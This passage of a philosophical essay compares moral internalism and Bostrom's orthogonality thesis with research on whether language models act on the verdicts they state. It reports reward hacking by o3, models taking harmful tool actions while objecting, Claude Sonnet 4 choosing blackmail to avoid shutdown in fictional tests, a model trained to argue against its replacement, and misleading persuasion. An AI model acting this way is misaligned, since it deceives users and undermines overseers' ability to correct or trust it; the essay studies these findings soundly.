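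Maaike Cima, Franca Tonnaer and Marc Hauser had reached a bolder conclusion in *Psychopaths know right from wrong but don't care* (2010). They asked 14 psychopathic offenders, 23 other offenders and 35 men with no criminal record about moral dilemmas in which harming one person would save several. All three groups judged harm by physical contact, such as pushing a man off a bridge, less permissible than harm from a distance, and the psychopathic group's pattern of answers matched the others'. However, a group of 14 is too small to rule out a moderate difference.

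Both studies leave it unclear whether the offenders judged the actions wrong themselves or only knew that others did. Aharoni's prisoners had to work out what other people considered wrong, which someone could do without having any moral views. *Beyond Trolleyology* describes a study that separated personal judgments from beliefs about society's. American online workers read moral dilemmas and said either whether they personally found an action acceptable or whether society would. If psychopathy affected only people's grasp of what society thinks, it should have been related to both kinds of answer in the same way. The results suggested that psychopathy is associated with differences in both people's understanding of society's standards and their own standards.

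Cardinale and Marsh (2015), in *Impact of Psychopathy on Moral Judgments about Causing Fear and Physical Harm*, found in three studies that psychopathy impaired people's judgements about frightening someone but barely affected their judgements about hurting someone physically. The usual dilemmas would miss this difference because most are about physical harm, whereas psychopathy mainly dulls people's response to others' emotional distress. The judgements about fear also predicted aggression used to get something. This fits an internalist view rather well, since the people who behaved worse also judged differently.

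Tassy, Deruelle and colleagues (2013), in *High levels of psychopathic traits alters moral choice but not moral judgment*, offer some support for externalism. They asked 102 students whether it was acceptable to sacrifice someone in each dilemma and whether they would do it. Students with more psychopathic traits were more likely to say they would do it, but no more likely to call it acceptable. *Rational, emotional, or both?* cites this and similar work to support the idea that psychopathic people can tell right from wrong but are not sufficiently motivated to act on it. It adds that moral conflicts seem to be less unpleasant for them. They can respond to emotional information when they attend to it, but do not seem to use it to make decisions.

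None of this refutes internalism. The students only said what they would do and did not have to push anyone. More importantly, internalists claim that moral judgement brings *some* motivation, and an offender who felt a faint reluctance and overcame it would fit that claim. No study has shown that offenders felt no reluctance at all. An internalist can also reply, as Hare would have, that an offender who felt nothing was only repeating what others call wrong. The studies do make it likely that people can become good at recognising moral reasons while those reasons have little effect on what they do.

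### A fraudster's dilemma for Habermas

Habermas's claim that an interpreter must assess reasons seems to offer an argument that understanding people's reasons makes a person behave better. If nobody can understand a moral reason without taking a position on it, then someone who understood many would have to take many positions, and surely some of them would affect what he did.

A fraudster might ring elderly people and pretend to be a grandson under arrest. He knows that a grandmother will think she should help family in trouble, feel ashamed to ask for proof, and want to keep the arrest from the boy's parents. He may even think that she reasons well, and he would agree that she ought to send money if her grandson really were under arrest. He has identified, reconstructed and judged her reason, and the fraud works because he judged it to be a good one.

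Any argument from understanding to good conduct therefore faces a dilemma. If assessing a reason means reconstructing or judging it, then understanding may well require assessment, but the fraudster has assessed the grandmother's reasons and still keeps making his calls. If assessing means accepting a claim and the commitments that follow from it, then assessment binds a person. If the fraudster had sincerely told the grandmother that he would never deceive her, she could hold him to it. But he can understand the claim that he ought not to deceive her without accepting it, just as the secretary understood his boss's request for coffee and turned it down.

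Being committed to a claim also doesn't guarantee that a person will act on it. On Brandom's account, Anna had committed herself to a claim about her children's safety without noticing. The man on the sofa had also accepted his sister's claim, yet he did not act on it. An argument that took the second option would therefore still need internalism, or a good upbringing, to get from commitment to action.

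### Someone whom no reason ever moved

A better reply for Habermas's defenders is that the fraudster can only be an exception, because someone who had never accepted any reason could not count as judging reasons.

This is easiest to see with reasons for belief. A woman at a bus stop looks at the timetable and her watch, says that the last bus has certainly gone, and still expects it. This would be odd if it happened once, but if she did it with every piece of evidence, we would stop thinking that she had judged any of it, because judging that evidence settles a question normally means coming to believe the answer. The same seems to hold for reasons to act. If a man agreed each time that the mushrooms would kill him and that he very much wanted to live, and then ate them, we would wonder what he meant by agreeing. The reply has the same form as Davidson's argument about belief, according to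 which a speaker can be wrong about any one thing but not about nearly everything.

The reply convincingly shows that judging cannot be entirely separated from accepting, but it leaves open which reasons must move a judge. The fraudster responds to evidence when he drops a story that makes people suspicious or stops ringing a number because a policeman answered. He is also moved by reasons that concern his own interests, so he knows what it is like for a consideration to count in favour of doing something. He can use that knowledge to understand a grandmother for whom other considerations count.

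To get further, a defender would have to show that nobody can judge moral reasons without having been moved by moral reasons in particular. Bernard Williams comes close to this claim in *Morality* (1972), where he imagines an amoralist who is fond of some people and occasionally helps them when they are in need. Such a man already knows what it is to do something because another person needs it, and he might come to extend this to people he doesn't know. Williams thinks that a man who cared for nobody would look more like a psychopath, and that trying to argue him into morality would be pointless. So ordinary affection, which a fraudster can have for his own grandmother, may be enough to give someone a grasp of moral reasons.

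The reply also allows for acceptance that came earlier and has since lapsed. The widow from the night shelter understands the reasons for her work as well as she ever did, and she probably could not have come to understand them so well if she had not once cared.

### Intelligence and final goals

The philosopher Nick Bostrom takes up the same question for artificial minds in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012). His orthogonality thesis is that more or less any level of intelligence could in principle be combined with more or less any final goal, meaning a goal that an agent pursues for its own sake. By intelligence he means skill at prediction, planning and finding means to an end. A machine far more intelligent than any human might therefore have as its only final goal counting the grains of sand on a beach, or making as many paperclips as possible.

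A philosopher who thinks that intelligence includes seeing what is worth wanting will not call the paperclip machine intelligent. Bostrom can accept her use of the word, since the machine is dangerous because it plans effectively. Derek Parfit imagined a man who cares about his pain in the ordinary way, except that he is indifferent to any pain he will feel on a future Tuesday. We might well call this man irrational, but he could still plan very effectively.

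Hume's view that knowledge alone cannot produce a desire would support Bostrom's thesis, but Bostrom says he does not need Hume to be right. Even if some beliefs do motivate, an agent might have other desires strong enough to override them. A very intelligent agent might also lack the motivating beliefs, or a machine's workings might be so unlike ours that "belief" and "desire" did not clearly apply to it. So strict internalism alone would not refute him. It implies that a machine which sincerely judged paperclips a waste of the planet would be somewhat reluctant to continue making them, but other desires could outweigh that reluctance.

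Understanding moral reasons does not require accepting them. On the dilemma's first option, a machine can reconstruct people's moral reasons, and even judge them correctly, and then use the results as a fraudster would, to find out which argument will persuade the people guarding the wire it wants for paperclips. Only the second option would count against the orthogonality thesis. A machine must understand people to plan well among them. If it could not understand their moral reasons without accepting them, and if accepting them moved it strongly enough, then the better it understood people, the more limited its choice of goals would be.

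The reply about someone whom no reason ever moved also applies to machines. A system that never changed its beliefs in response to evidence, or its plans in response to failure, would not be judging anything. But it would not be intelligent in Bostrom's sense either, so the thesis already excludes it. The reply does not rule out the paperclip machine unless one can also show that grasping moral reasons takes some experience of being moved by them.

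Bostrom's thesis is about which combinations of intelligence and goals are possible, so one possible machine of the right kind would make it true. The thesis does not cover how common such machines would be, or whether a system that learnt to judge reasons from human writing would tend to pick up some of the motives that usually go with them.

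## Whether language models act on the reasons they accept

Researchers can partly test whether language models have picked up such motives by comparing the judgements the models write with what they do as agents. In some experiments, models judged correctly and then acted otherwise, but some training methods made their judgements and actions match much more closely.

### Motivation without feelings

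We can ask whether a model's judgements motivate it without settling whether it feels anything. A model's verdict, as the term is used here, is its answer to whether a reason is good or an act is right. A verdict motivates the model if changing the verdict changes what the model does.

Suppose a charity uses a model to write and send its appeals. The director has drafted a letter saying that a clinic will close on Friday without more money, but the accounts show that the clinic has funds for a year. The model judges the letter misleading. This judgment may have no effect, and the model sends the letter as it would an honest one. It may lead the model to correct the letter or refuse to send it. Or the model may use the judgment for another purpose. If it aims only to raise money, it might send the letter only to donors who have never asked about the accounts.

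A model that uses its verdict as a means also passes the test, because it would have sent an honest letter to everyone. The fraudster's judgements about grandmothers affect what he does in the same way. Telling whether a model is guided by its verdict or only uses it requires changing the goal as well. If the charity asked the model to protect its reputation instead of raising money, the scheming model might drop the letter, whereas a model guided by its verdict would object to the letter under either instruction. The guided model could be described as just having honesty as a further goal, which seems harmless as long as that goal stays the same when the instructions change.

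Most experiments only count how often what a model says differs from what it does. An occasional difference doesn't show that the model's verdict has no effect on its actions. A man who accepts his sister's reasons for visiting his uncle, and visits on three Saturdays out of four, is probably moved by those reasons. Agreement doesn't show that the verdict guides the model's actions either, since the model might have done the right thing anyway.

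### Working out the answer and pressing another button

The clearest gap comes from a simple game. Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Greedy Agents*, gave Google's model Gemma 2, in its version with 27 billion parameters, a set of coloured buttons that paid out random rewards. Some buttons paid more on average than others, and the model had 50 presses to collect as much as it could. A player who always presses the best button so far may never discover a better one. A standard rule avoids this by giving each button a score, which in its usual form is

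average payout so far + √(2 ln *t* / *n*),

where *t* is the number of presses so far and *n* is how many of them went to this button. Suppose that after 20 presses, red has paid 0.5 on average over 12 presses and blue 0.4 over 2. Red scores 0.5 + 0.71 = 1.21 and blue scores 0.4 + 1.73 = 2.13, so the player should press blue. A button that nobody has pressed comes before both.

The researchers told the model to write out the rule, calculate the scores and act on them. Its calculations picked out the right button 87% of the time. Yet even when they did, it pressed that button only 21% of the time, and 58% of the time it pressed the best of the buttons it had already tried. (The paper's introduction gives 64%.)

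The model's conclusion had little effect on its choice here. But when the researchers made the model try every button at the start, it did almost as well as the rule, so it could act on information about payouts and mainly failed to act on the conclusion that it should try something new. Rewarding two smaller Gemma models for their results in the game made them explore more. Schmied and colleagues also trained a model on recorded games by a player who followed the rule. It learnt to play about equally well with or without the calculations in the recordings, so a model can learn the right behaviour without the reasoning behind it.

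Gemma 2 dates from 2024, and the size of the gap is a poor guide to current models.

### Cheating that a model disowns

METR, which tests AI models independently of their developers, found a gap between the reasons a model accepts and how it acts that is harder to explain by a lack of ability. *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) describes programming tasks on which OpenAI's o3 sometimes got a high score by gaming the scoring instead of doing the work. After one such attempt, METR asked o3 whether its plan adhered to the user's intention, and it answered "no" ten times out of ten. On some other tasks o3 reliably defended what it had done, so it wasn't just apologising whenever it was questioned.

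These verdicts came after the act, and a person who takes a shortcut without thinking may also admit, when asked, that he shouldn't have. But METR also tried making the user's wishes clear in advance. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Machine Intelligence Research Institute, 2026) reports that o3 planned to game the task in 16 of 20 runs with the original instructions, and in 19 of 20 when METR added a request to use only methods the task's designer likely intended. The difference may be chance, but the request didn't help. Presenting the task as research with real-world consequences didn't help much either, since o3 still gamed it in 14 of 20 runs.

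Such cheating was rare on most tasks, and METR found it in 0.7% of runs on a larger and more varied set. METR suggests that its scored tasks are more like the exercises on which developers reward models for high scores than like the conversations in which models learn to respect users' wishes. If so, o3 had learnt what users want in one setting and how to get points in another, and what it learnt about users had little influence on how it behaved when it was being scored.

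Models can also object to an act while they carry it out. *Lumen-bench* (2026) tested how models that can operate software tools respond to harmful requests in several languages. Models made substantive use of a tool in 16,822 cases. In 8.57% of these, the model took the harmful action while refusing or raising an ethical objection in words, and in 86.19% it complied without refusing or objecting.

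The gap also varied widely between models. Llama-4-Scout showed it in 50% of its cases and GPT-4.1 in 1%. Two of Meta's models, Llama-4-Scout and the small Llama-3.1-8B, produced about half of all the contradictory responses, although they account for only a ninth of the cases. Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 never made substantive use of a tool, so there was nothing to compare. A gap this uneven is unlikely to be inherent to language models and looks more like a fault in how developers trained some of them.

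Promises are even less informative than objections. In *Towards Identity-Preserving LLM Agents under Model Transition* (2026), three models pledged strong compliance with their rules in every run, then broke the rules under pressure in 2.9% to 6.2% of runs. They usually complied, but there were no runs without a pledge to compare against, so we can't tell whether pledging made any difference.

### What models say about their own values and reasons

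Several studies compare what a model does with what it says about itself in general. Huang, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing But Not Doing*, gave ten models a questionnaire about values such as security, achievement and benevolence. The models then considered 3,000 situations taken from requests for advice on Reddit and chose between courses of action that each expressed a different value. The correlation between the values the models professed and the values their choices expressed was 0.32, compared with 0.41 for 47 people who did the same.

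People evidently show a similar gap, so the figure for models doesn't reveal a defect specific to them. The models also only picked answers in these situations, so this compares two kinds of answer. Someone who ranks security low among her own values does not contradict herself by advising a stranger with three children not to gamble his savings. *Mind the Gap* (2026) adds that the size of such gaps depends on how researchers ask the questions.

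In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) asked models to predict their own behaviour, such as how often they would abandon a correct answer when a user pushed back. Across nine sets of tests, the predictions barely correlated with what the models did (0.04). Showing a model the exact test questions raised the correlation to 0.24, but its answers about "capable AI agents in general" predicted its behaviour just as well (0.28). Models also predicted less harmful behaviour for themselves than for AI agents in general.

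This is a good reason not to rely on a model's assurances. But a model's judgment about what it should do can influence its behavior even when its prediction about what it will do is wrong. Similarly, a woman who thinks lying is wrong may wrongly predict that she will never lie, while her belief still keeps her honest on most days.

A more direct question is whether the reason a model gives for a choice is the one that led to it. Freedman and Toni (2026), in *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making*, had models choose between two options, such as two drugs, each with a low, medium or high rating for efficacy, safety, durability and how easily patients keep taking it. The model also named the attribute that mattered most. From several thousand choices, the researchers estimated how much weight the model gave to each attribute, using the equation

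log-odds of choosing A = constant + sum of (weight × A's advantage on that attribute).

Suppose the constant is zero and the weights are 1.5 for efficacy, 1 for safety and 0.5 for durability. Drug A is one level better on efficacy and two levels better on safety, but two levels worse on durability. The contributions are 1.5, 2 and −1, which add up to 2.5, so the model should choose A about 92% of the time. Safety contributes most, so it counts as the driver of the choice.

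Equations of this kind correctly predicted 80% of new choices, but the attribute the model named matched the estimated driver only 61% of the time. Some mismatches may be close calls. In the example, a model that answered "efficacy" would count as wrong, although efficacy contributed nearly as much as safety. The models also hardly ever named a plainly irrelevant attribute, such as the symmetry of the packaging. So the ratings influenced the models' choices in a regular way, and the reasons the models gave described that influence fairly well but not reliably.

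### The same act for a different reason

Other experiments suggest that a model's assessment of an act does matter, at least to what it learns from performing it. In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues trained models to write code with security flaws. According to *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), the models then began to give toxic and harmful responses to general questions. This did not happen when the training code was secure, or when the requests presented the insecure code as educational.

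The model learnt to write flawed code in both versions, but it wronged the person who had asked for the code in only one. A model that couldn't tell the versions apart would have learnt the same thing from both. But it could have told them apart without disapproving of anything. People who secretly plant flaws in a client's program probably say other vicious things, and teachers who prepare an exercise mostly don't. A model that has learnt to predict both kinds of people could pick up the rest of their character along with the code. To do that, it has to reconstruct why somebody would write such code, but it doesn't have to judge whether they should.

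Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues reported something similar later that year. Models that had learnt to cheat on programming tasks went on to misbehave in other ways, but did so much less if their instructions during training had described the cheating as permitted. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) confirms that models given such instructions cheated but otherwise behaved about as well as models that had never learnt to cheat.

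The same researchers then tried to get this effect with a belief instead of an instruction. They trained a model on artificial documents that described this kind of cheating as compatible with good behaviour. The model came to assert this when asked, maintained it in debate and under hostile questioning, and judged its own cheating more favourably. By the standard suggested earlier for assistants, it had a position, because its verdict survived rephrasing and argument. Yet when it learnt to cheat, the misbehaviour spread anyway, so the belief was less effective than a sentence or two of permission.

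Perhaps the permission worked because it was in front of the model whenever it cheated, while the model used the belief only when a question called for it. People also have beliefs like this, such as beliefs about exercise that they consider only when a doctor asks. The permission may also have been less effective than it seems, since *Conditional misalignment* (2026) warns that common remedies can hide the bad behaviour until some feature of the context triggers it.

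### Training on reasons

If a model can hold a verdict without acting on it, developers might do better to train it on how verdicts connect to actions. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) compared ways of doing this at Anthropic. They started with Claude Sonnet 4, which in fictional tests sometimes blackmailed someone, sabotaged research or framed a person for a crime when this served its assigned goal. They trained copies of it on different texts and measured the length of each text in tokens (words or parts of words).

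| Further training | Rate of misconduct |
|---|---|
| None | 22% |
| Resisting similar temptations (about 30 million tokens) | 15% |
| Resisting them and reasoning about the ethics (about 30 million) | about 3% |
| The same, with more examples (about 85 million) | about 1% |
| Advising users who face ethical dilemmas (3 million) | about 1% |

The examples of resisting temptation all showed the right conduct, but the assistant explained itself in some and simply continued its task in others. Examples with explanations reduced misconduct far more than examples of good conduct alone. The training texts in the last row showed the assistant helping people with their own problems, such as how to reach a reasonable goal without breaking the rules, and contained no temptations for the assistant itself. The quality of the advice mattered a great deal. Misconduct rose to 19% when the researchers left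 out a final step in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit Anthropic's written principles.

This experiment comes closest to the functional test. When the researchers changed how the model judged other people's choices, its own conduct changed too. But the better texts differed from the others in more than their reasons. The researchers had produced them by instructing the model to be open, respect established rules and leave final decisions to humans, so the model may have learned a cautious temperament from them as much as an argument.

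de la Fuente and Conmy (2026), in *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models*, varied the ingredients separately in a much simpler case. They trained a small model to put its answers to mathematical questions in a box, then checked whether it also boxed its answers to other questions. After training on examples alone, it did so 10.3% of the time. When each example began with the sentence "I always put my final answer in" a box, this rose to 94.5%. But when the sentence was a neutral remark about the question belonging to a larger set, the model still boxed 62.5% of its answers. The researchers have no explanation for this. Other filler sentences had smaller effects, so the content of the sentence mattered, but some of the benefit of "reasons" may come from having any extra sentence there.

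The sentence about boxes also states a policy without saying what is good about it. For richer behaviour, de la Fuente and Conmy used real explanations. Advice that explained why animal suffering matters made a model show more concern for animals than similar advice with only practical reasons. The same method also worked for self-preservation. A model trained on explicit arguments for its own continued operation argued most strongly against being replaced. In one case, it did so while a user repeatedly asked for a short note about a fault.

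That result casts doubt on the hope that models act on reasons because the reasons are good. If they did, a poor argument for staying switched on should have had less effect than a sound one for sparing animals. The experiments didn't compare the two effects on a common scale, but they do show that training can tie a model's behavior to an argument its developers would reject.

Reasons may not be necessary either. *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models* (2026) reports that rewarding beneficial traits also produced good behaviour in areas the training did not cover. *Self-CTRL* (2026) directly strengthens the connection between a model's behaviour and the rules it states for itself by rewarding agreement between them, whatever the rules are. However, the researchers suspect that a model may follow its rules on the training examples but not on new ones.

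Developers care about reasons mainly because they cannot write a rule for everything. On 29 October 2026, OpenAI revised the document that describes how its models should behave. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models need to understand human intentions and values to use good judgement in cases their instructions don't cover. According to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *OpenAI更新《模型规范》* (2026), the company says its current models don't yet fully follow the document, and that it is exploring training methods to help them internalise its principles.

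### Persuading without being persuaded

The reasons discussed so far bear on the model's own conduct. A model trying to convince somebody, like the lawyer with her jury, needs to know only which reasons the hearer will find good.

Dönmez and Falenska (2025), in *I understand your perspective*, studied this on Change My View, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and mark the replies that change their minds. They gave three models posts on social and political questions and one chance each to change the writer's view. They then used classifiers to detect what each reply conveyed besides its argument, such as trust, support, a shared outlook or factual knowledge. Nearly all the models' replies expressed trust, often with the phrase "I understand your perspective". Human replies that had changed somebody's mind expressed trust much less often and were more likely to convey knowledge or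 a shared outlook.

Paid readers then compared 100 of the successful human replies with replies by GPT-3.5-turbo, an OpenAI model that was already old. In 83% of cases, most readers thought the model's reply was more likely to change the writer's mind. This preference was about as strong when the model's reply offered only trust as when it offered both knowledge and trust.

The readers were guessing about someone else, and none of the original writers saw the models' replies, so the experiment measured how persuasive the replies looked. Dönmez and Falenska describe the results in terms of Habermas's communicative action, in which people reach agreement by building trust and shared knowledge. But if a reply succeeds because "I understand your perspective" makes its reader receptive, and would have succeeded with a worse argument, Habermas would call it strategic. Saying "I understand your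 perspective" also involves a claim to be sincere, and when a model opens nearly every reply this way, readers have little evidence that the claim is true.

In 2025, Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues measured how persuasive 19 models were when discussing political issues with nearly 77,000 people in Britain. Post-training and instructions aimed at persuasion made the models more convincing, largely because the models made more factual claims. Where these methods increased persuasion, they also tended to make the claims less accurate.

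A model that acts on its assessment of evidence should become less willing to make a claim as the support for it weakens. These models made more claims and got more of them wrong, so whatever ability they had to tell good evidence from bad did not restrain them enough. The experiment can't show whether they recognised the false claims as false, so it can't distinguish carelessness from deliberate use of what they know about convincing people.

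### Whether the guidance comes from understanding or from training

When a model acts on its verdicts, it might do so because it understands the reasons or because post-training has taught it to act on them. Claude Sonnet 4 almost certainly understood what blackmail is. Kutasov and colleagues give an example of reasoning by models that chose blackmail. The model calls its plan "an ethical gray area" and notes that it could count as blackmail, but goes ahead because being shut down would stop it from serving its goal. After training on advice, a model in the same situation called the plan a betrayal of basic ethical principles and accepted the shutdown.

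The verdict changed from a grey area to a betrayal, so the training may have done more than strengthen the motivation to act on an existing verdict. The example therefore fits Smith's view that a change of mind brings a change of motivation as well as it fits the externalist's view.

Better evidence comes from cases where a model's conduct changes but its understanding doesn't. When the researchers gave the AI in one of the fictional tests a name other than Claude, the model misbehaved considerably more, though it understood the situation equally well. Post-training had evidently taught it how Claude behaves, and under another name it relied more on what it had learnt from stories about AI. In a different experiment, de la Fuente and Conmy found that harmless further training could erase the good conduct instilled by earlier training, yet leave the model's abilities intact.

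Understanding still seems to determine how widely a model applies what it learns in training. If a model learns not to blackmail anyone by training on advice about other people's dilemmas, it must have some grasp of what the cases have in common, and most of that grasp probably came from pretraining. Without it, each lesson would stay confined to the kind of case used in training, like the boxes around mathematical answers. But the same grasp also lets bad lessons spread, as Betley's experiment showed, so whether the model's behavior gets better or worse depends on what it is trained on.

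Even good training generalizes only so far. After largely eliminating misconduct in its original blackmail tests, Anthropic published further case studies in 2026 in which agents altered records or mislabelled transcripts in simulated workplaces. The kind of upbringing Habermas relied on in his argument has similar limits. A child whose parents taught her not to lie to her family may still need to learn not to lie to customers.
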